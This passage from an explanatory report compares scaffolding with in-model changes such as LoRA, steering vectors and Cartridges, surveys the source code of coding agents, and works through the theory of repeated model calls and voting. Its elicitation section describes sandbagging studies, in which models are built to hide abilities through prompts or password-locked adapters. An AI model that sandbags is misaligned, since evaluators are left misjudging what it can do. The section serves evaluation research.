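| What a person can read | instructions, code and messages | very little directly | very little directly | one direction, whose meaning needs testing | the intended target, but not the side effects |

The user of a scaffold pays for a longer context and more calls on every task. Fine-tuning costs much more at the start, but afterwards the model runs at its original speed. LoRA makes fine-tuning cheaper by reducing the memory that training requires, which for GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Because a developer can compute W + BA once and save it, LoRA also adds no delay to each call, unlike earlier adapters that inserted extra layers. Hu and colleagues measured delays of 21 and 30 per cent from two of those designs, on single short inputs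 to a medium-sized GPT-2. However, a merged model cannot easily serve requests that need different adapters in the same batch, which is a drawback for a company with many customers. Keeping the adapters separate solves this but makes the model somewhat slower.

Changes made in text and code are the easiest to move between models. The repair program for the discount function would run with any model that can write a shell command, though it might work better with some than with others. A steering vector from Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so it can't be added to the activations of Llama-3-8B, which have 4,096. Mistral-7B's activations also have 4,096 numbers, so a vector from Llama-3-8B would fit, but the two models were trained differently, and there is no reason to expect the same direction to mean the same thing in both.

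Scaffolds also have a safety advantage. As AISafety.info points out, the reasoning that passes through a scaffold is usually in plain text or code, which people can inspect much more easily than the large arrays of numbers inside a model. For example, two models working on a problem together might exchange messages in English. But a reader of those messages sees only the steps between calls, and the scaffold doesn't make the computation that produces each message any easier to understand.

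Steering vectors fall somewhere between scaffolding and fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues argue that a single direction at a known layer is easier to study than an adapter spread over every layer, since researchers can compare it with other directions. But when they computed vectors for the same purpose in two different ways, the resulting directions were almost at right angles, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05 (1 would mean parallel). Yet on three of their test models, vectors from both methods restored a similar share of correct answers at the same layer. So a vector that works is not necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour it produces.

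### Borderline cases

Some methods, such as soft prompts, leave every original weight unchanged but still do not count as scaffolding. A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors placed at the start of the input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. It is called a prompt and acts much like extra context, but its vectors generally match no actual text, and nobody can type them into a chat window. Adding a soft prompt changes the model's scores even when the tokens in c stay the same, so soft prompts belong with adapters. Hu and colleagues found prefix tuning, a method of this kind, hard to train, and adding more trainable numbers sometimes made the results worse. Prefix tuning also leaves less room in the input for the task.

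Trained stored contexts are harder to classify. As a model reads, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses when it processes later tokens. Software keeps them in the KV cache, which providers reuse from one call to the next. The cache is large. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 70B, which needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. Ordinary caching doesn't change any score, so it is plainly outside the model.

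A Cartridge replaces the cache for a long document with a much shorter one, whose keys and values come from training. Eyuboglu and colleagues had the model generate conversations made up of questions and answers about pieces of the document. For each conversation q, they compared the model's next-token probabilities with the document text C in the context, π_θ(y | C, q), to those with the Cartridge Z in its place, π_θ,Z(y | q). Training adjusted Z to bring the second set close to the first and left the model's weights θ unchanged. A simpler method, training the cache to predict the document word by word, reproduced the text perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then handled other kinds of questions about the document badly.

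On the long-document tests, Cartridges worked as well as having the full text in context, while using 38.6 times less memory. One Cartridge held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The book was too long for the model's context window, but with the Cartridge, a small LLaMA model translated better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), which extends the method to large document collections, reports that the reduction in length is usually between 10 and 100 times.

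A Cartridge belongs with soft prompts and adapters, not scaffolding. A user with only a text interface cannot make one, no text produces its keys and values, and Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it as a small set of added parameters. It resembles scaffolding in that it is meant to imitate a change in c, and a program can load and unload it like a file. The program that chooses which Cartridge to load is part of a scaffold.

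Test-time training changes weights while the model is in use. Eyuboglu and colleagues discuss designs, such as Titans and TTT, that compress what they read into a memory of fixed size and update that memory with steps similar to those of ordinary training. Test-time training is a change inside the model, even when the memory starts empty for every new text, because the update rule is part of the model's design and developers have to train such models from scratch. A scaffold could also pause to fine-tune an ordinary model on what it had found so far. The decision to fine-tune would be part of the scaffolding, but the fine-tuning itself would change the model by producing new weights, θ′.

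Decoding settings fall on the scaffold's side. The best known is temperature, T, which controls how the software turns the model's score zᵢ for each token i into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5. The probabilities change, but the model computes the same scores in both cases, and the test compares the scores. Many interfaces let users set the temperature without access to the weights.

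A scaffold can include a fine-tuned verifier. Suppose one model, with weights θ, writes 100 solutions, and a second model, with weights φ trained to judge solutions, picks the best. This is scaffolding for the first model, because θ and the model's own scores are unchanged. The system as a whole still required training to produce φ. A claim that a system improved "without any training" should therefore hold for every model in it. The one-time cost of the system includes training the verifier.

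Tools that a model has learned to call, such as Toolformer's calculator, involve both kinds of change. The program that runs the calculator is part of the scaffold, and the model's tendency to call it is in the weights. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need four scores, one for each pairing of the old weights θ or new weights θ′ with the old scaffold s or tool scaffold s′. In an invented example, the scores might be S(θ, s) = 20, S(θ′, s) = 22, S(θ, s′) = 25 and S(θ′, s′) = 45. The training alone would then add 2 points, the tool alone would add 5, and the two together would add 25, so 18 of the 25 points would depend on having both.

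### Getting a model to show what it can do

For simple requests, evidence suggests that changes to c can be more powerful than changes inside the model. This matters because tests that use only prompts and scaffolds would be a poor guide to what a model can do if changes inside it were always more powerful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Another model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The averages below cover two sets of concepts for each model.

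| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Best steering method, with a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Simple steering, with a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prompting and fine-tuning performed almost equally well on the smaller model, but Wu and colleagues had limited resources and fully fine-tuned it for only 20 of the 500 concepts in each set. Prompting was clearly ahead on the larger model, which was presumably better at following instructions. Each concept had only 144 training examples, half of them examples of the concept, and more data might have helped the trained methods.

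Steering works better for broad behaviours than for specific ones. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), the best steering method scored 2.94 on Gemma-2-9B for the broadest behaviours, close to prompting's score of about 3.0. For the most specific behaviours, it fell to 1.72 and two simpler methods fell almost to zero, while prompting stayed at about 3.0. One explanation is that a constant push cannot reproduce the uneven shifts Heyman and Vandeputte measured, because an instruction matters at some words and not at others. When they trained a small function to set the steering strength at each token, steering compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

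All this concerns behaviour that the model produces readily when asked. Turner and colleagues argue that steering might also bring out abilities that no prompt can. They imagine a model that has learned to imitate poets who write eloquently and mathematicians who write awkwardly. It may have what it needs to write eloquent mathematics, but it assigns such text a low probability in every context because the training data contained none. This is a thought experiment, but it fits with a result by Mishra and colleagues (2026), which Tan and colleagues cite, that steering can move activations to points that almost certainly no prompt produces.

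Evaluators worry most about sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers study this by building models that hide an ability they are known to have. Tan and colleagues did so in two ways. In one, they put an instruction to answer incorrectly in Qwen2.5-7B's context. The model got 4 of 100 multiple-choice science questions right, compared with 96 when instructed to answer honestly. In the other, they trained an adapter that made the model answer wrongly unless a password came before the question. It got none right without the password and 94 with it.

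A scaffold can undo the first kind of lock by deleting a sentence from c. The second kind is in the weights, and an evaluator without the password has no obvious prompt to try. Fine-tuning can bring out the hidden ability without the password, as Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) showed by training password-locked models on correct answers. Tan and colleagues report that *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates techniques for revealing hidden abilities, recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. In 2026, steering methods worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on several locked models of this kind.

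These locks are artificial, and a model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training might be harder or easier to unlock. Still, they show why the definition of the elicitation gap includes modest fine-tuning. An evaluator with only text access to a model cannot steer it, and can fine-tune it only if the provider offers that service. With prompts and scaffolds alone, the evaluator could record a score near zero for an ability the model has.

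## What scaffolds in use contain: evidence from their source code

A developer who can only send text to a model and read its replies has to add everything else in ordinary code. Much of that code is public, and two studies from 2026 examine the source code of coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues read eleven systems, about four million lines of code, and *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers thirteen. Six systems appear in both samples, so the two studies cover eighteen in total.

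### Choosing and reading the systems

Barbaste and colleagues wanted systems that differed in design philosophy, maturity and market position. They chose the main coding agents of four model companies (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Mistral Vibe) and seven open-source projects. For contrast, they included among the seven OpenClaw, a personal assistant that hands coding work to other agents. Rombaut began with 22 candidates from SWE-bench results, surveys and popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, then kept those that were made for coding, had readable source code and were not near-copies of one another. The source-code requirement ruled out Claude Code, because Anthropic does not publish its source. Barbaste and colleagues used a copy of the source circulating in March 2026, and they call this the least reproducible part of their study.

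Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, sub-agents, and extensions. Source code is better evidence about these than documentation or prompts. For example, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, includes a warning to the model that the editing tool will return an error if the model has not read the file first, but they found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

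Source code cannot show which part of a scaffold improves results, and neither study ran its systems on a common set of tasks. Rombaut left out published scores because the systems had used different models, which probably affect the scores more than the scaffolds do. Some of what a model receives is also missing from the code. For example, OpenAI's servers send Codex its current instructions for each model, and the copy in the program is only a fallback. Both studies used language models to help read the code, and Barbaste and colleagues used Claude Code, one of the systems they studied. Both studies' authors report checking the findings against the source.

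### From tool description to result

Willison explains a tool call with a question about the weather in San Francisco:

1. The harness puts an instruction in the context that describes a weather tool, `get_weather(city_name)`, and the format for requesting it.
2. The model's reply contains the text `get_weather("San Francisco")`.
3. The harness finds this request in the reply, usually by matching a text pattern, and runs the function.
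4. The harness adds the result, 61° and partly cloudy, to the context and calls the model again.
5. The model uses the result to write its answer.

Most current scaffolds describe tools more formally, with a name, an explanation and a list of arguments and their types. Each of Claude Code's 43 tools also has code that checks the arguments, checks permission and displays the call to the user, plus a setting for whether the tool can safely run at the same time as others. When the model requests several file reads and searches in a row, Claude Code runs up to ten at once, but it runs edits and shell commands one at a time.

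Scaffolds also have to handle faulty tool calls. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, converts numbers that the model has written as text, such as "42", into actual numbers. Pi, an agent with a deliberately small core, runs none of the tool calls in a reply that reached its length limit, because an incomplete argument can still look valid and a call to write a file could save only the beginning. A 90-line example harness from Barbaste and colleagues adds any tool error to the context as text, so the model can try something else. It also cuts tool results after 25,000 characters.

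Rombaut found between 0 and 37 tools per system. Aider, one of the oldest coding agents, has no tools that the model can call. The user chooses the files, and Aider extracts the edits from the model's reply. In systems where the model chooses its own actions, the tools always cover reading, searching, editing and running code, though a single shell tool can cover all four.

Each tool needs a description, which takes up space in the context window. Claude Code therefore leaves many descriptions out at the start and gives the model a tool for finding them. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that this shortens the initial prompt by about 40 per cent. Hermes does something similar when descriptions of external tools would fill more than a tenth of the context window.

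### Editing files and finding code

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved more problems with SWE-agent's special commands than with a plain shell. SWE-agent's developers introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands and output formats a model uses to work with a computer. In their 2026 survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first showing by experiment that a better interface can substantially improve a fixed model's results.

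The interface matters when a model edits a file. To repair the discount function, the model has to change one line. Rewriting the whole file would use many tokens and might change other lines by accident. Identifying the line by number is risky because models often get line numbers wrong, and an earlier edit may have moved the line. Many scaffolds instead require the model to supply the old text and the new text, and they make the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. If `return price - percent / 100` appeared in two functions, the tool would return an error, and the model would have to include a neighbouring line to identify the right one. Rombaut found this method in five of the thirteen systems.

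Exact replacement fails if the model gets a space or a quotation mark wrong. OpenCode then tries up to nine ways of matching the text, some of them approximate. Gemini CLI tries four levels of matching and, if all fail, calls a model to correct the old and new text. Approximate matching prevents some failed edits, but it can also change the wrong passage. Developers seem to think the best editing format depends on the model. Aider has 13 formats and picks one for each model, and OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a different editing tool from the one it gives most others.

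The model has to find the relevant code before it can edit it. Eight of the systems Rombaut studied leave the search to the model, which runs text searches with programs such as grep and reads the matching lines. Others analyse the code in advance. Aider builds a graph of which files refer to which others and ranks the files with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It multiplies the weight of names mentioned in the conversation by 10 and that of files already in the chat by 50, then gives the model entries in order of rank until it reaches its token limit. AutoCodeRover, an agent for repairing reported faults, can use the project's tests to give the model a list of the five functions with the highest suspicion scores. Code scores highly if failing tests run it often and passing tests rarely run it.

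### No embeddings and no agent frameworks

None of the eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues' sample searches code using embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. A program can store an embedding for every part of a repository and retrieve the parts closest to a question. Barbaste and colleagues checked each system's source code and the list of outside software it needs. They found embeddings used only for other purposes, such as OpenClaw's search of past conversations and an optional extra that searches Aider's own manual.

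The study also found that none of the eleven systems runs its agent on a general agent framework, which is a library, such as LangChain or AutoGen, that supplies a ready-made loop, tools and memory. The developers of each system wrote their own loop. OpenCode comes closest to an exception because it uses an outside library to call models and pass on their tool requests.

Neither finding holds for all coding agents. In Rombaut's sample, Prometheus runs on LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, and Moatless Tools lets the model search code by embeddings. Both agents are much less popular than the best-known ones. OpenClaw has no code search of its own, so the finding about embeddings is based on ten systems.

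Barbaste and colleagues advise developers against using either embeddings or frameworks. They argue that code changes too fast for stored embeddings to stay accurate, and that frameworks hide the exact prompts, which makes faults harder to find. These arguments are reasonable, but the study did not test them. Developers may have avoided embeddings because text search was good enough and easier to build, which would not show that embeddings are useless. Barbaste and colleagues also document how much these developers copy from one another, so the eleven similar choices were not all independent.

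### Keeping the context within its limit

Every command and result makes the context longer, and Rombaut counted seven ways of dealing with this among the thirteen systems. Some cut old material. SWE-agent, for example, can keep only the first result and the most recent ones. Cutting at every step would keep changing the start of the context, and the provider could not reuse its stored computation, so a setting lets SWE-agent cut less often.

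Other systems limit growth from the start. AutoCodeRover allows at most 15 search rounds and shows at most three full results per search. Prometheus keeps a separate list of messages for each stage of its work and clears some of these lists before a retry.

Seven of the eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues' sample wait until the context reaches a set size and then have a model summarise it. This is called compaction. Suppose the context is c = (p, h, r), where p is the standing instructions, h the older steps and r the most recent ones. The scaffold adds a request q for a summary, draws the summary z from π_θ(z | p, h, r, q), and continues with

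c′ = (p, z, r)

The summary is the output of a model call, so it can contain mistakes or omit something important. If h included the exact error message from a failed test and z does not, later calls won't have the message unless the agent runs the test again.

Claude Code starts compaction when fewer than about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain. It replaces images with short markers, has the model write a summary, and then puts up to five files back into the context. Gemini CLI starts compaction when the history exceeds half the model's limit, and keeps the latest 30 per cent word for word. In the version Rombaut read, it also made another model call to check whether the summary had left out anything essential. OpenCode gives the model its previous summary to update, which helps keep early decisions in the summary through several rounds of compaction. Hermes saves the old conversation,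 starts a new one from the summary, and lets the agent search the old one.

### Notes and skills kept between sessions

Compaction helps within a session, but anything an agent needs in a later session has to be stored outside the context. The simplest method is a text file in the project, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, where the programmer writes instructions such as how to run the tests. The scaffold adds this file to the context at the start of a session.

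Some scaffolds also let models write the notes. In Codex, a model extracts useful facts from recent sessions in the background, and a sub-agent without network access merges them into stored files. Gemini CLI has a sub-agent that reads finished sessions, but it puts its suggestions in an inbox for the user to approve. Hermes keeps two short files, limited to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and loads them only at the start of each session. Edits the agent makes during a session don't change the context until the next one, so the provider can keep reusing its stored computation.

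An agent that saves notes automatically could save a mistake as easily as a useful fact. Requiring the user's approval offers some protection but takes the user's time. Rombaut found that agents built for benchmarks usually keep no notes, which makes sense because each benchmark task should be independent of the others.

Skills are another kind of stored text. A skill is a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file with a name, a short description and instructions for a type of work, such as preparing a software release. The folder may also include scripts. The scaffold usually starts by putting only the names and descriptions into the context. If a description fits the task, the model requests the full instructions with a tool call. Nine of the eleven systems support skills, and eight of them load the instructions only when needed.

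Since a skill becomes part of the model's instructions, a malicious one could direct the agent to do harm. Hermes scans skills before installing them and can quarantine suspicious ones. It also runs a background agent that writes new skills from completed tasks and revises old ones. The system can therefore change with experience while θ stays fixed, but the source code cannot show whether these skills improve later work.

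### Tests, limits and retries

The repair program in the discount example stopped when the model wrote "exit", whether or not the tests passed. After each edit, Aider can run the tests and a linter, a program that looks for likely errors in code. If either reports a problem, Aider sends the report to the model and asks for another attempt, up to three times by default. Hermes checks once, when the model tries to finish. If the model has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works, Hermes rejects the final answer and continues the loop.

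Other checks detect when an agent is making no progress. Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls in a row and, after 30 turns, starts asking a model whether the agent is stuck. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical calls. By default, Hermes only adds a warning to the tool's result, but it can be set to stop after eight identical failures.

Retries can also begin from a fresh copy of the task. The fixed pipeline Agentless generates 20 candidate repairs by default and chooses among them by majority vote. SWE-agent can make several complete attempts and have another model choose the best. Moatless Tools treats possible actions as branches of a tree, scores each from −100 to 100, and uses the scores to decide which branch to extend. It keeps each branch's file changes in memory. DARS-Agent also searches a tree, but at each branch it resets its working environment and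 repeats every earlier command, which takes more computation as the tree deepens. Rombaut found that eleven of the thirteen systems combine at least two such patterns, so a label like "ReAct agent" leaves out much of what a scaffold does.

Scaffolds also control which commands may run. Codex first applies written rules that allow a command, forbid it or require approval. Users can add their own checks as small programs called hooks. When a command needs approval, a separate model can review it, and Codex treats a late or malformed review as a refusal. The operating system then restricts which files and network addresses the command can reach. Hermes has a mode that skips approval, but it still forbids twelve patterns of destructive command.

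These controls mostly guard against damage to the user's computer and files. Barbaste and colleagues found no general instruction to refuse harmful requests in any of the eleven systems' prompts. Such refusals depend on the model's training and the provider's safeguards.

### Starting a sub-agent

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. In most systems, the main model starts it with an ordinary tool call whose argument describes the work. The scaffold then creates a new context with that description and instructions, chooses which tools to allow, and runs another agent loop. When this loop ends, the scaffold returns the sub-agent's final message to the main model as the result of the tool call.

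Suppose the main agent needs to find where a large project calculates discounts. A sub-agent might run 20 searches and read ten files, then return one paragraph naming the relevant function. The scaffold adds only that paragraph to the main agent's context, which saves space, but the main agent doesn't receive any detail the sub-agent left out.

Systems differ in how much they give a sub-agent at the start. Codex can copy the whole conversation, only the last few turns, or nothing. Hermes provides no conversation history and never gives a sub-agent a tool that the main agent lacks. By default, it runs at most three sub-agents at a time, and they cannot start others. Claude Code can copy the main agent's exact instructions into a sub-agent's context so the provider can reuse stored computation. It also has a mode in which one agent coordinates workers through research, synthesis, implementation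 and verification, and each worker has 16 tools.

Sub-agents are common, but Mini-swe-agent and Aider have none, and Pi offers them only as an extension. The source code doesn't show whether sub-agents are worth their extra cost. Later experiments address that question.

### Mini-swe-agent and Claude Code side by side

Mini-swe-agent's central class runs much the same loop as the repair program in the discount example, but checks its limits before each model call. Each command starts in a new shell, so a change of directory in one command doesn't carry over to the next. The often-quoted figure of 100 lines refers only to this class. The full project, including the code for connecting to models and running commands in isolation, has about 5,000 lines.

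Claude Code differs from mini-swe-agent in all seven subsystems, and Barbaste and colleagues use it as their example of the most developed tools and sub-agents. Codex has more code, though, and Hermes has more tools.

| Subsystem | Mini-swe-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | runs commands one after another | runs safe tool calls together |
| Connection to the model | many providers; one template for the instructions | Anthropic's models; 12 to 15 sections of instructions |
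| Tools | a shell | 43 tools with typed arguments |
| Memory and context | keeps the full history and crashes if it exceeds the window | summarises old steps; keeps notes for each project |
| Safety and permissions | limits on steps, cost, time and malformed replies; optional isolation | rules, a model that assesses risk, and questions to the user; optional isolation |
| Sub-agents | none | sub-agents that can start others |
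| Extensions | programmers can replace its Python components | hooks, skills, plugins and outside tool servers |

The two systems' developers have reported similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, but with different models and at different times. Much of Claude Code's additional machinery serves purposes that the benchmark does not measure, such as protecting a user's files. The similar scores suggest that a simple scaffold can be enough for this kind of task, though the extra parts may still help on longer or riskier work.

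### What changed between April and July 2026

Barbaste and colleagues had studied eight of the systems in April 2026, and they compared those versions with the July ones. They had no source code for Claude Code newer than March, so the code comparison covers at most seven systems. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe from 35,600 to 63,000. Aider, which volunteers now maintain, received only 18 sets of changes. OpenHands, another open-source agent, reduced its methods for shortening the context from ten to three.

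Features spread quickly between scaffolds. In April, only Claude Code left tool descriptions out of the context until the model searched for them. By July, three systems did, although one of them, Hermes, was new to the study. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hook events and added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions. OpenHands can read plugins in Claude Code's format, and OpenCode looks for skills in Claude Code's folders.

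Some instructions disappeared. OpenAI's newest prompts for Codex no longer tell the model to avoid fixing unrelated faults, or to wait for a request before committing changes to the project's history. Mistral Vibe dropped its ban on commits and now explains how to make them. Barbaste and colleagues think that newer models need fewer such reminders. This is plausible, but companies may also have changed their minds about what users want.

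They similarly present the switch to exact replacement in Mistral Vibe's editing tool as evidence that stronger models need less help from approximate matching. But according to a footnote in their paper, the old tool never applied approximate matches and used them only to write more helpful error messages, so the change gives little support to their explanation.

The growth in code is also weak evidence that models need more help, because it includes features such as Codex's voice interface and plugin marketplace. In OpenCode, about three-fifths of the non-test code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and the libraries that connect other programs to it.

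## Why repeated calls can make a fixed model more capable: theory

In a self-prompting loop, such as the one that repaired the discount function, the scaffold feeds a model's output back to the same model. At step t, the program draws an output yₜ from π_θ(y | cₜ) and builds the next context, cₜ₊₁ = u(cₜ, yₜ). The rule u might append the output, store part of it, or run a command and add the result. According to theory, repeated calls help partly because they add computation and partly because they give the scaffold a chance to outvote or reject bad outputs.

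### Computing power from intermediate steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Much of the work within a layer happens in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass stays the same length however large the problem is. Some problems seem to need a longer chain as they get larger. If a text describes a thousand swaps among five cups, the obvious way to find where every cup ends up is to update their positions one swap at a time.

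*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how much more a transformer can compute when it can write intermediate tokens before answering. The gain depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the input length n.

| Intermediate tokens | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰, a class for highly parallel circuits of fixed depth |
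| about log n | at most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| about n | among others, everything a finite-state machine can do (a device with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time) |
| any polynomial in n | exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first two rows are real restrictions only if some widely believed but unproved conjectures about computation hold.

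The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step, the machine reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol, moves one place and may change its state. The transformer writes one token per step to record the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Its attention finds the current symbol by adding up the recorded moves to locate the machine's position, then looking up the last token that recorded a write there. So t tokens are enough to imitate t steps. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer in roughly n² + t² operations, so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P.

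The construction assumes idealised attention, a slightly generalised normalisation step, and internal numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It shows that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not produce them.

### A universal computer made of prompts

A model with a limited context window that always picks its most probable token has only finitely many possible inputs, so by itself it is no more powerful than a finite-state machine. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connects an existing model of this kind to an external memory that stores values under names. In each cycle, a program takes the next prompt from memory, fills in stored values, calls the model, and saves any assignments in the reply, such as `x = "1"`. The program can do little more than match text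 patterns and add to whole numbers, so the decisions have to come from the model.

The system then simulated U₁₅,₂, a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. This machine is universal, meaning that it can simulate any other Turing machine given a suitable description on its tape. Each state became one prompt template, with a slot for the current symbol. In state A, for example, the model must reply, in a compact notation, "write 0, move right, go to state B" if the symbol is 0, and "write 1, move right, stay in state A" if it is 1. Filling in the symbols gives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tested all 29 on Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and every reply was correct. Since each step is correct whatever the rest of the tape contains, a run of any length is correct too.

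Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used no separate memory. Their program adds each output to the end of the text and moves the context window forward by one symbol, so the text works as a queue. With one prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. Some rules have to add two symbols at once, because otherwise the unread text could never grow and the system would have only as much memory as its input.

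Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that how much of this power belongs to the model depends largely on how the context is managed. A loop that keeps replacing old text with a short summary has a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. A loop that only appends one token at a time has memory proportional to its input, and external storage can remove the limit. If the scaffold can run Python programs, the system is universal whatever the model does, because Python is already universal. Cui and colleagues also object to proofs that let a model's precision or context window grow with the input, because these describe a series of ever larger models rather than a single model that somebody could deploy. On this view, a coding agent that compacts its context escapes the constant memory limit because it can also write files.

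Proving that a system can simulate any computer does not show that it will solve a given problem. Universality guarantees that a program exists for every algorithm, but somebody still has to find the algorithm and write the program. Flan-U-PaLM's correct replies to those 29 prompts would not help with the discount function from the earlier example unless the tape already contained a method for repairing code. The proof also depends on every step being right, and Schuurmans found the behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he found no prompt that made the model handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably.

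Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer of finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, while a loop with a memory and simple tools can. They also tested three models on 1,300 expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. In the loop, one call chose the next operation, another computed it, and a program wrote the result back into the expression. With 30 operators, the loop scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than a single call, depending on the model. On short expressions it was sometimes no better, or worse. For GLM-4.5-Air, the loop reduced mathematical mistakes from 341 to 126 but increased cut-off or badly formatted outputs from 11 to 90, since each added call can also fail.

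### How errors add up, and what voting does

Suppose a task has s steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The task then succeeds with probability pˢ. For p = 0.99 and s = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose that the scaffold calls the model three times at each step and takes the majority answer. The majority is right if all three calls are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each:

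q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.99, q is 0.999702, so the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. Tripling the number of calls raises the probability that all 100 steps succeed from 37 per cent to 97 per cent (q¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.971).

This calculation needs the three calls to fail independently, which is a lot to ask of one model reading the same context three times. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model of shared errors. With probability ρ, a single draw decides whether all the voters are wrong together, and otherwise each voter errs independently. The correlation between two voters' errors is then ρ. If e = 1 − p, a majority of three is wrong with probability

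ρe + (1 − ρ)(3e² − 2e³)

With p = 0.99, this gives the following chances of completing 100 steps, if the steps are still independent of one another.

| Correlation ρ | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 37% |

More voters hardly help. At ρ = 0.3, even an unlimited number would leave an error rate of ρe = 0.003 per step, so all 100 steps would succeed only 74 per cent of the time. By a common formula, N correlated votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, points out that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

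Combining different models may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and that the models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

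Voting lowers accuracy at a step where the model is usually wrong. If each vote is right with probability p = 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time, and this figure approaches zero as the number of independent votes grows.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

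Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh series of calls for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the new position. The system keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every vote. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less probable by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins a step, and the system completes all s steps, with probabilities

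P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

P(task) = P(step)ˢ

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a system that requires a lead of two votes (k = 2) would complete the million moves only about 35 per cent of the time, but with k = 3 it would do so about 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, so the total number of calls grows roughly as s ln s.

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning. The system made no mistakes in over a million moves, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting. It also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would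 have been if errors were independent, but discarding the long or badly formatted responses made this less frequent.

The experiment is good evidence that the formulas work when the steps are small and about equally easy. It is weaker evidence about problem-solving, because the prompt contained the strategy and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose such a puzzle so they could study carrying out a plan separately from making one.

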